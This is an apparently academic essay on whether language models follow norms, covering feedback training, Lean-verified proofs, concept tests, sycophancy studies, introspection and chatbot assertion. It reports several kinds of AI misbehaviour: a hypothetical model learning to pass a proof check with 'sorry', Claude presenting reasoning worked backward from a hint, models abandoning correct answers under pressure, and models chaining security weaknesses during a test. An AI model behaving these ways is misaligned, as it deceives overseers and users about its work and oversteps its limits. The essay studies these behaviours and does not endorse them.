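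A child who points at a cat and says "dog" may hear "No, that's a cat. Listen, it's meowing." The reply supplies the right word and a reason for using it. If a rater gives a low score to a model's ten-sentence answer about aquariums, the score does not show which sentence was wrong. The training program has to isolate the error by comparing many answers. Developers can also train a model on corrected answers, which are more like what the child hears, but the program then treats the correction as more text to predict.

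Another difference is that repair in conversation goes both ways. A four-year-old can tell her father that the animal he called a cheetah is a leopard, and he may have to admit that she is right. In feedback training, a rater's scores change the model, but the model has no way to dispute a score it has received. This difference fits Schlangen's distinction between conforming to a norm and participating in one.

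The fact that a model cannot dispute a correction does not settle whether it has learned a norm or only a regularity. A one-year-old cannot dispute a correction either, and may begin to say "cat" just because that word gets a smile.

### Causes and reasons

A critic may object that a reward is only a cause, whereas a reason is something you can consider and then accept or reject. For example, if a friend tells you that goldfish can learn when to expect food, you can ask whether that shows they remember for longer than three seconds. But the reward does not have to appear in the text the model reads. It changes the weights, much as a pill might change someone's mood, so the model does not seem to act for a reason when it behaves differently as a result.

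This objection applies to toddlers too, because their first corrections are causes. A parent's smile affects what a child says next long before the child knows what a mistake is. If nothing that began this way could become responsiveness to reasons, no child would learn to respond to reasons. Sellars's account of pattern-governed behavior was meant to explain how children make this change.

The critic can strengthen the objection by considering older children. If a teacher marks 7 + 5 = 12 as wrong, an eight-year-old can count on her fingers and protest. Feedback training does not allow for such a protest. If raters reward 13, the training formula makes 13 more likely, even if the model could prove that they are mistaken.

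The two do learn differently in this respect, but what they end up with may not differ. Years of propaganda or a blow to the head could also change what the pupil says without giving her any reason to change it, and we would not conclude that she had never believed anything for a reason. Developers can likewise change a model's weights without persuading it of anything, but the model might still respond to reasons when someone is using it and its weights are fixed.

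So neither the fact that rewards are causes nor the reply about toddlers settles whether a model has learned a norm or only a regularity. To find out, we need cases in which meeting the standard and earning the reward require different answers. A pupil who has learned arithmetic will keep saying 12 when the teacher smiles at 13, at least until the pupil gives in, and will think that the teacher has made a mistake. For a model, the equivalent of 13 is a false answer that raters like, or a bad answer that gets past an automatic check.

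### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematical proof is the best place to look for such cases, because the standard doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or a machine wrote the proof, and anyone with a computer can repeat it.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they can do so only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next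 day, and that both are now public.

This is a problem for Sambrotta's claim that a model's norms concern only which words tend to occur together. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so there was no usual continuation to copy. Each step the model wrote had to follow from the earlier ones, by a standard that applies to every mathematician. Sambrotta could still say that the model conformed to this standard without following it, but it is no longer enough to say that the model has learned the wrong standard.

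Lean can accept a proof that does not meet the standard. The word "sorry" marks a step that the author has not proved, and an author can declare a new axiom, which may amount to assuming the result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* discusses an OpenAI release of ten proofs and notes that the main files contain neither. It also explains that Lean's kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. If it isn't, the theorem may be true without settling the conjecture.

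Suppose a careless developer rewards a model for every file that runs, without checking for "sorry". In a thousand attempts at a hard problem, the original model produces one real proof and ten files with "sorry" in place of the difficult step. Both kinds of file earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the trick remains ten times as common as the proof. With β close to zero, about ten out of every eleven answers would use the trick. The training would have succeeded by its own measure, but the model would have learned to get files past a check rather than to prove theorems.

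Shapira and colleagues call this kind of problem a specification failure. If raters favor flattery, the reward accurately reflects their preference, but if an automatic check rewards a bad answer, the developers have failed to build the check they wanted. This counts as a failure only because there is a standard of proof apart from the reward, which mathematicians use when they decide that the check needs repair. A model would show some grasp of the same standard if it pointed out that a step was missing even though writing "sorry" in its place would have earned full reward.

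Where there is no automatic check, people have to read the proofs. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduces a much larger set of results that OpenAI had published on October 6. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), not all of these results had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of those without "could have issues".

Mathematicians want more from one another than checked proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher complains that one of OpenAI's papers spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial idea without comment. The Lean version confirms the result but gives the researcher no understanding of it. In the space of reasons, a person who makes a claim should be able to help others see why it is true, and Lean's kernel does not test for that ability.

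The kernel also does not make anyone responsible for the result. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model generated the arguments, but that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. On Brandom's account, OpenAI seems to have undertaken that commitment, not the model. Someone who thinks models can meet the shared-norm condition might answer that research groups often take responsibility for a junior member's work, and nobody infers from this that the junior member has no thoughts about it.

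### Written principles

Developers can also write a standard down and train a model on it. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, because feedback based on explicit rules need not inherit the biases of human raters. One such method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. A model writes an answer, criticizes it using a written principle and revises it, and developers then train the model on the revisions. A model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human ratings in the reward.

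Suppose the principle is "Prefer the true answer, even if most people believe something else." A grader that has learned the facts about goldfish will reward "weeks", and the true answer will rise to 0.83 as before. Under the same principle, a grader that has learned the popular error will reward "three seconds" as the true answer, and the wrong answer will rise to 0.92. This is a practical version of Brandom's objection to regulism. The grader learned to apply words such as "true" and "honest" from how people use them, so a written principle does not replace the community's practice.

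Written principles matter to the dispute about causes and reasons. Developers can train a model to recall a relevant principle and reason from it before answering. The model's working then contains a consideration that could count as a reason, which a bare score does not provide. If the model writes that most people say three seconds but that the principle is to prefer the truth, and so answers "weeks", it is at least going through the steps we would expect from someone acting on the principle.

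The model may still be discussing principles only because such passages earn a reward. Researchers could test this by changing only the principle. If the new principle were to report what most people believe, a model that was using it should switch to "three seconds" and explain that this is the common view, not the truth. A model that had only learned to write about principles before answering "weeks" would still answer "weeks" after discussing the new one.

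## Whether the systems hold to what they say

A pupil who knows what a prime number is can judge a number her class has never discussed, such as 91. If she says it is prime, she should accept that 7 does not divide it. She should keep her answer if a classmate merely scoffs at it, but withdraw it if he points out that 7 × 13 is 91. If the teacher asks why she thought 91 was prime, she should give her actual reason. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes to follow a norm, but if following one shows in conduct at all, it should show in these four ways.

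Researchers have tested language models on all four. A model that fails such a test may still think, but poorly, just as a pupil who gives in to scoffing may still have had a belief. A model that passes may only be conforming to the norm, for instance because its training text contained many similar cases. The most informative experiments are therefore those in which a system that applied the standard would answer differently from one that had only learned what people usually say.

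### New cases

If a restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets have been disturbing its customers, a guest with a well-behaved guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a guest with a squawking parrot does the reverse. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) used cases like these in five experiments on 13 models, reported in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. The four rules concerned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. For each rule, one case violated both the wording and the purpose, one violated neither, and two violated only one of them.

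A model could do well on published cases by remembering how people had judged them, so Nunes and colleagues wrote new versions for their first experiment. By January 2025 they had collected judgments from 115 people and four models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) whose training data ended by May 2024. Wording and purpose both affected the judgments of the people and of every model. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new versions than in the old ones, which the researchers had not predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction. No results showing this shift had been published, so the models cannot have learned it from them.

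However, the new cases closely resembled the old ones. A naughty monkey became a noisy parrot, and the four rules stayed the same. The experiment therefore rules out rote recall of the published cases, but a model could still have learned a pattern that covers all stories of this kind.

A second experiment used four newer and smaller models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3. The researchers varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement and 7 strong disagreement. The models' average judgments stayed close to people's, with a median correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model that had only learned to answer "7" to certain stories would have answered backward when the scale was reversed.

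A system that had learned only people's usual judgments would agree with them even if it was not following a norm. Two of the experiments were better at distinguishing imitation from norm-following. Earlier research had found that people give more weight to a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more weight to its wording when they must wait 15 seconds. Telling a model that it has four seconds does not change how much computing it does before it gives a one-digit answer. The remark should therefore not affect the answers of a model applying the rule, while a model imitating people should give more weight to the rule's purpose, as hurried people do.

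GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the remark about the time limit, which counts against simple imitation in those models. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed their answers in the same way as people, which suggests some imitation. But when the researchers changed the instructions, the time limit had a much less stable effect on these two models than the rule's wording and purpose did. The other four models also changed their answers, but in ways that matched people only partly or went in the opposite direction.

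The last experiment used five models available in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference to the judgments of three models and modest differences to those of the other two. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign of fluent mastery, since a competent speaker does not need to deliberate about whether a guide dog is a dog. But a model that relied on a shallow regularity might not benefit from more time either.

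Other tests ask a model to explain a concept and then use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified more than a quarter of the examples (guessing would have misclassified half) and failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its own words did not rhyme.

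Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. People misunderstand concepts in orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly. A teacher can therefore learn a lot about what a student understands from a few questions. If a model can misunderstand in ways that people do not, the teacher would learn much less about it from the same questions.

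All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the argument about tests does not depend on the rates, and it also applies to the restaurant cases. A person who judges the guide dog and the parrot sensibly almost certainly understands the rule, but we have less reason to assume that a model does. GPT-4o's judgment of its own poem is harder to interpret. The model could apply the standard for rhyme to what it had written, which Brandom's parrot could not do, but the standard had not guided the writing.

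### What follows from a claim

If you are obliged to answer a question, you are permitted to answer it. It follows that if you are not permitted to answer it, you are not obliged to. The two inferences are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested both inferences on five models released in 2024. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the inference from "not permitted" to "not obliged" every time, but the inference from "obliged" to "permitted" only 57 percent of the time. Its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, accepted the first 82 percent of the time and the second 38 percent. When the researchers included a solved example of each kind of inference, GPT-4o's acceptance of the second rose to 82 percent.

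GPT-4o's answers, taken at face value, often implied that people were obliged to do something they were not permitted to do. Ozeki and colleagues think this inconsistency often came from the way a question expressed permission. For example, one question asked whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health." GPT-4o answered that it does not, because "can choose to" suggests that doing so is optional, and many English speakers would agree.

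It is not always clear which standard a model should meet. In the usual logic of obligation, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", because anyone who posts the letter has either posted it or burned it. Most people find this inference strange, and Ozeki and colleagues counted it as a mistake. GPT-4o accepted such inferences 60 percent of the time without examples, but rejected all of them after seeing a solved example. The example may have taught GPT-4o nothing new about obligation and only shown which of two standards the questioner had in mind.

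Some of the mistakes resembled human ones. GPT-4o correctly answered 94 percent of the questions about obligation and permission that fitted common sense, but only 72 percent of those that did not, such as those with a premise that nobody is obliged to care for their children. People are also more likely to accept an inference if they already believe its conclusion, so this kind of failure is weak evidence that a system does not think.

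Newer models are also sometimes inconsistent. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the principle required it to go straight on again. Both choices killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

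On Brandom's account, a speaker who states a principle is committed to its consequences, and GPT-5.2 did not act on them. But it answered the two questions separately, so it could not have noticed the conflict. A person might also apply a principle to one case and forget it in another a year later. A more revealing test would be to show the model both answers and see whether it withdrew one or found a relevant difference between the cases. Capable models seem more consistent in less emotive settings. For example, Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a model's bets and decisions from a single degree of belief.

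### Pressure and evidence

A speaker who never changed an answer would be consistent but not responsive to reasons. To find out whether a model holds to its claims in the right way, researchers have to give it both good and bad reasons to withdraw them.

Suppose Model A corrects 90 percent of its mistakes when a user supplies evidence, but also abandons 85 percent of its correct answers when a user merely insists that they are wrong. Model B corrects 60 percent of its mistakes and abandons 5 percent of its correct answers. Model A corrects more mistakes, but evidence makes little difference to it, since it changes its answers nearly as often without any. The gap between the two rates, 5 points for Model A and 55 for Model B, is a better measure of responsiveness to evidence than either rate alone.

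Most experiments measure only how models respond to pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" led models to change between 4 and 11 percent of their answers. When users asserted something false, the models reversed between 13 and 27.5 percent of their initially correct judgments. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in in 18 percent of trials. "Are you sure?" gives some information, since teachers often ask it when a pupil has made a mistake, but it gives no reason to prefer any other answer.

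More recent models seem to resist pressure better. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 developers between June and September 2026, in conversations where a user made the same demand four times, whatever the model replied. In one conversation, a user who claimed to teach math insisted that 5 × 9 is 54 and became contemptuous. A model counted as giving in if it agreed or said the answer might be 54.

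Across all the conversations, more capable models gave in less often. The rank correlation between capability and how often a model gave in was between −0.64 and −0.69, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. The more capable models were also newer, so Parikh cannot tell whether capability or newness mattered. They were more likely to support their position with evidence, as we would expect from a speaker who had a reason for keeping it.

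But only two of Parikh's nine scenes are about facts. In most of the others, the user wants something the model should not write, such as a false doctor's note, or wants it to approve a bad plan. In one scene, a user is leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop. Models gave in 83 percent of the time, and the GPT-6 models did so by warning the user twice and then apologizing for dwelling on the risks. Parikh acknowledges that they said nothing false and that a reasonable person might do the same. Apologizing for a warning does not withdraw the claim that the plan is risky.

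None of the scenes gives the model a good reason to change its answer, so a model that never did would get a perfect score. This is a problem because developers may have trained the models for exactly such conversations. In the first three scenes, Anthropic's models stood firm while naming the user's feelings 77 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for OpenAI's. Parikh concludes that developers train how models refuse as well as whether they refuse. A critic could say that a model which holds to 5 × 9 = 45 has likewise only learned to resist angry users. To answer this objection, researchers would have to show that the same model gives up a wrong answer when an equally angry user is right.

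*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) comes closer to doing this by combining evidence with pressure. In the experiment, 19 models rated claims on an ordered scale. Supplying evidence often made their ratings more accurate in neutral conversations. But when a user expressed a view, many models shifted their ratings toward it even if the evidence contradicted it. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 50.5 to 7.4 percent when the user appealed to an authority.

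Deferring to an authority can be right, as when Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction. But it is a mistake to defer to someone who merely mentions an authority while denying what the evidence in front of you shows. These models were therefore responding to the wrong thing, perhaps because their feedback training had rewarded agreement. Evidence did improve their ratings when nobody was pressing them, however, so they differ from the creature Stoljar and Zhang imagined, which never responds correctly to evidence.

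A model can also hold to an earlier answer that the evidence does not support. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports tests in which models received evidence that did not settle a question, so it made sense to decline to answer. One model, Gemma, declined 32 percentage points less often when the assistant had given a confident answer earlier in the conversation.

In the same experiment, the model gpt-oss declined to answer 41 points more often when the user was insistent. This may be an effect of pressure, but the user had also asked the model to confirm a claim, and a model that could not confirm it from the evidence might reasonably decline. The experiment changed the speaker and the wording together, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

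Even in a single conversation, it can be hard to tell whether a speaker has withdrawn a claim. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, an exchange reported in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. The model opposed a ban, partly because such companions can give people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to assume long-term studies had found that companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model replied that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make a ban more defensible, but it never said the earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described a revision without making one.

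One exchange can only illustrate the difficulty. Because Muhammad stipulated the finding and provided no studies, a conditional answer may have been right. Muhammad also considers the objection that people often forget what they have said or play down a change of mind, so few ordinary conversations would meet such a strict standard.

### The reasons a model gives

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, which had to be 5 because 6 + 9 is 15. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got there, the model described the method taught in school, of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

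Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums internally without such a guide. Other models also seem to have developed their own methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also from 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three of them represented numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix.

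Claude's explanation was a false account of how it got the answer, but a good justification for the answer. A person may remember that 7 × 8 is 56 and, if someone doubts it, justify it by adding up eight sevens. Brandom's scorekeepers ask what entitles a speaker to a claim, which need not be what went on in the speaker's head. So the addition study shows that Claude described its own method incorrectly, but it doesn't show that Claude had no reason to offer for its answer.

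Another of Anthropic's examples is more damaging. Researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backward from the hint to find steps that would lead to it, then presented them as its reasoning. These steps did not justify the answer, because Claude had chosen them to fit the answer.

The same techniques can also show that an intermediate step contributed to an answer. When the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that it represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Behavior alone could not have shown this, since Ned Block's machine would also answer "Austin", but without such a step. Anthropic cautions that its method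 captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions.

People are often wrong about their reasons too. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap what someone has chosen for something else, and many people then explain a choice they did not make. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers can detect such errors only because they have a separate record of the original choice. It also describes a 2021 brain-computer interface study in which misleading feedback influenced people's reports more when the internal evidence for their decision was weak. People in that study could be very confident in wrong reports.

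Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the processes behind their judgments. The 2026 paper adds that people may still be able to report what information they used. Someone who decides that a restaurant guest broke no rule may know that the good behavior of the guest's guide dog mattered, without knowing how her brain weighed it. By this standard, we should not expect a model to describe its internal paths, just as we don't expect people to describe their neurons. But a person who carries the 1 on paper can usually report that she did. Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had used another method, a mistake people would not normally make.

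Mayne and colleagues did not look inside the models. They asked whether a model's explanations help others to predict what it will do. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its verdict. Five other models then each predict its verdict on a similar patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

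gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion, as GPT-5.2's explanation of its choice about the car did.

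These gains are modest, but they are some evidence that models' explanations are related to what the models later do. They are weaker evidence about the reasons behind that behavior, because an explanation can predict behavior without describing its cause. A politician's slogan may predict how she will vote even if she votes that way because her donors want her to.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to make the smallest change to a text that would reverse their own verdict on it. For example, a model that had classified a review as positive had to edit the review so that its own verdict would become negative. Larger models succeeded much more often. This suggests that they can identify what their verdicts depend on, but a model might also succeed by knowing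 which words would make almost any reader call a review negative.

The same doubt arises whenever a model describes itself correctly. A model may truthfully call itself a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, just because its developers trained it to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives this example and notes that models' reports about themselves are also often inaccurate. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state's influence on the report must also stay inside the model, which rules out inferring the state from the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting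 it into words.

For introspection, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only a suitable causal connection between a model's state and its report. The paper counts it as introspection when a model reads its own writing and infers how random its word choices were. This would not count under the stricter definition, since anyone who read the same text could draw the same conclusion.

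The evidence for anything stricter is mixed. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), in the tasks it examined, a simple classifier given only a representation of the input did as well as the models' own reports about themselves. In such cases, a correct report does not show that the model has special access to its own states. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned during training to make good decisions long before they could report faithfully on how they made them. The ability to report then appeared quite suddenly.

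Children also use animals' features to tell dogs from cats before they can explain how they do it. So a system that explains its answer falsely, as Claude did with its addition, may still have had good grounds for that answer. The cosine example is harder to excuse this way because the answer was based on the user's hint.

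## Whether a thinker must belong to a community

Some philosophers would say that a model does not think because it does not belong to a community, even if it held to its claims, gave them up only for good reasons and described its own reasoning accurately. "Community" can mean the people from whom a thinker learned its norms, the people who correct it now, or the people who recognize it as answerable for what it says. Robinson Crusoe learned English from other people, but nobody on his island corrects him. A parrot's owner teaches it to say "red" and corrects its mistakes, but she wouldn't accuse it of lying if it said "red" when shown a lime.

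A language model learned its norms from a community, since people wrote most of its training text, but it only partly has people to correct it. Raters and other models corrected it during feedback training, and users still do, but a user's correction rarely affects anything beyond that conversation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) compares feedback training with teaching a dog to sit for a treat. The dog already wants treats, but developers have to give the model both the reward and a stake in getting it. The reward stops when training ends, but the behavior it produced remains.

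The dispute is mostly about recognition, and philosophers have examined it through assertion, the act of stating something as true. Suppose a chatbot tells Rosa that the last ferry leaves at nine, but it leaves at eight and she has to spend the night on an island. A friend who had told her this would owe her an apology. Theories of what the chatbot did differ on who, if anyone, owes her one.

### Who answers for a false statement

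Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Part of a chatbot's function is to be informative. It also switches between making factual claims, asking questions and telling stories, and we object to a falsehood only when the chatbot presented it as fact. Finally, it can defend, explain and retract its statements, as we expect speakers to do. But Williams and Bayne also see serious objections, because an assertion seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions, some grasp of what the listener has in mind, and the right relation to the norms of asserting.

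One way around these objections is to say that the chatbot speaks for someone else. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and Nickel holds the father responsible for what she says. If Rosa used a chatbot on the ferry company's website, the company might likewise be responsible for the mistake.

If she used a general-purpose chatbot, it is harder to say whom it was speaking for, since its developer has probably never looked at the ferry timetable. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, raise a further difficulty for this view. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing themselves, but a spokesperson who has to put that person's view into words makes an assertion about what the person believes, and is at fault if it is wrong. A chatbot that composes its own answers resembles the spokesperson, so it would have to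 meet the requirements that the theory was meant to avoid.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If you order chocolate through it and receive socks, the retailer that sold you the assistant owes you an apology. But if the assistant wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks the retailer owes you nothing, because nobody there controlled the remark or could have predicted it. The obvious one to complain to is the assistant, but it seems unable to answer for anything. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that such systems speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

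This underestimates what organizations can take responsibility for. A newspaper will print a correction when a freelance writer gets a date wrong, even though the editor neither wrote the sentence nor foresaw the mistake. A company that invites millions of people to ask its chatbot about anything could similarly take responsibility for the chatbot's mistakes.

If the chatbot had been right about ferries two hundred times, Rosa would have had some reason to believe it, even if nobody accepted responsibility for what it said. Similarly, she has reason to trust an accurate thermometer whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue otherwise in *The Testimony Gap*. Following Brandom, they hold that only a moral agent can give reasons, and that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them.

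Butlin and Viebahn think that the chatbot asserted nothing. They hold that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Training for correctness may satisfy the first requirement. The second requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot because a chatbot has no interests. So nobody asserted that the ferry leaves at nine, unless a person or company was using the chatbot to say so.

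They illustrate the last part with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it would be odd to say that pressing the button punishes it. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also cannot explain its readings, defend them or do anything else with words. They think that if it had those abilities, it would be less obvious that the thermometer was not asserting anything.

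The last part cannot apply to each assertion separately. If a dying man lies about where he hid his will, he has no reputation left to protect, but he has still made a false assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could say that he is the kind of being for whom losing credibility can be bad. Their objection to chatbots would then depend on Haugeland's question of whether a speaker has to care about anything.

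Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make proto-assertions. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may have only some of the abilities that asserting requires. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which shifting a model's internal activity in a particular direction made it treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way made it treat true statements as false. This suggests that the model has states somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne think it plausible that toddlers come closer than chatbots to full assertion.

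Others deny that assertion comes in degrees. Green and Michel, who wrote about machine speech in 2022, compare it to a bet, which is either placed or not. Sambrotta also rejects the comparison with young children. The idea of proto-assertion fits the evidence that models have some of the relevant abilities and lack others, but it doesn't settle who owes Rosa an apology. If the toddler actually went to the park, her parents can correct what she said, and in a few years she will do it herself. Nobody has such a settled role in correcting a chatbot.

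Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that users only make believe that the chatbot asserts things. On this view, its text is literally meaningless but serves as a prop, as a banana might serve as Brutus's dagger on stage. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist largely by repeating people's remarks and asking stock questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. He worried that such programs could cause delusions, but Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

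On this view, only a fictional character told Rosa about the ferry, and that character cannot apologize to her outside the fiction. Rosa was not pretending that the ferry left at nine, but Mallory points out that make-believe can teach us about the real world, as when we find a town on the map by imagining Italy as a boot. Rosa was in effect using an instrument that gave a wrong reading, and she might still complain to its maker. Williams and Bayne object that, on this account, the only real difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator is that the chatbot makes a better prop.

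Sambrotta also finds the idea of make-believe helpful, and calls the chatbot's statements "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions but no speaker who undertakes a commitment. Even if that is right, it does not follow that chatbots have no thoughts. Mallory separates whether a chatbot's text means anything from whether its network represents anything, and notes that a parrot's brain may represent things even if its squawks mean nothing. A critic who argues that chatbots cannot think because they cannot assert needs something like Brandom's claim that thoughts get their content from the practice of making and assessing claims.

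### When only people can be accountable

*Asymmetric Communication* uses Brandom's theory to argue that people are always responsible for what a model produces. According to the paper, only the human in a conversation with a model enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and the model's output has a standing only if humans take it up, so an answer that nobody reads has none. The paper holds that all of this remains true of more capable models, although it becomes easier to forget.

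The paper applies this to a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported in July 2026. During a test, models pursued a narrow goal by combining weaknesses in computer systems in ways their designers had not foreseen. Löhr treats a lack of control as a reason to doubt that any human is responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* replies that people set the goal and the limits, so those people remained accountable even when the models acted too fast for anyone to supervise.

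This is a reasonable account of who should answer for such incidents today. The paper also makes the stronger claim that no behavior could show that a model had undertaken a commitment, because a commitment is a position in a practice, not an ability. It supports this with Kripke's argument about isolated rule-followers, but that argument applies to people too, and a model in conversation is not isolated. The uptake condition is also doubtful, since someone can express a belief in a diary that nobody else reads.

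*Asymmetric Communication* argues that an AI system could not gain a position in the practice by its own efforts, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

### Conventions among models

Models might not need people to admit them to a human community if they could form their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of models could at least agree on a name. In most of their experiments, each group had 24 agents running the same model. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters as a name. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent was given the results of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group.

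The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did so by about the fifteenth round, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to how agents responded to past games. In games with two names, M and Q, agents almost always repeated a name that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. With longer histories, they treated the two names differently. After one sequence of two failed games, agents in one experiment chose M 85 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout that sequence, the agents chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like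 this pushed whole groups toward M.

To decide whether such an agreement is a norm, Anagnou and Salge propose a definition based only on behavior, so that it can apply to animals and machines as well as people. First, members of the group must come to behave in the same way. Second, they must maintain the pattern socially, which means that they have something at stake and can reward or punish one another by affecting it. Third, other groups in similar conditions must be able to settle on a different behavior.

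Each part of the definition has a test. Researchers can check whether behavior in the group becomes more uniform. They can remove the members' means of rewarding and punishing one another and see whether the pattern disappears. They can also restart the group many times and see whether it always ends up with the same pattern. Anagnou and Salge used these tests to assess published experiments and did not run new ones.

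| Case | Behavior becomes uniform | Members maintain it | Other outcomes possible | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in a dry area drink at the same water source | Yes | No | Not needed | No |
| Trading firms compete to have the fastest connection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A model gives up a correct answer to agree with a simulated group | Yes | No | Not needed | No |
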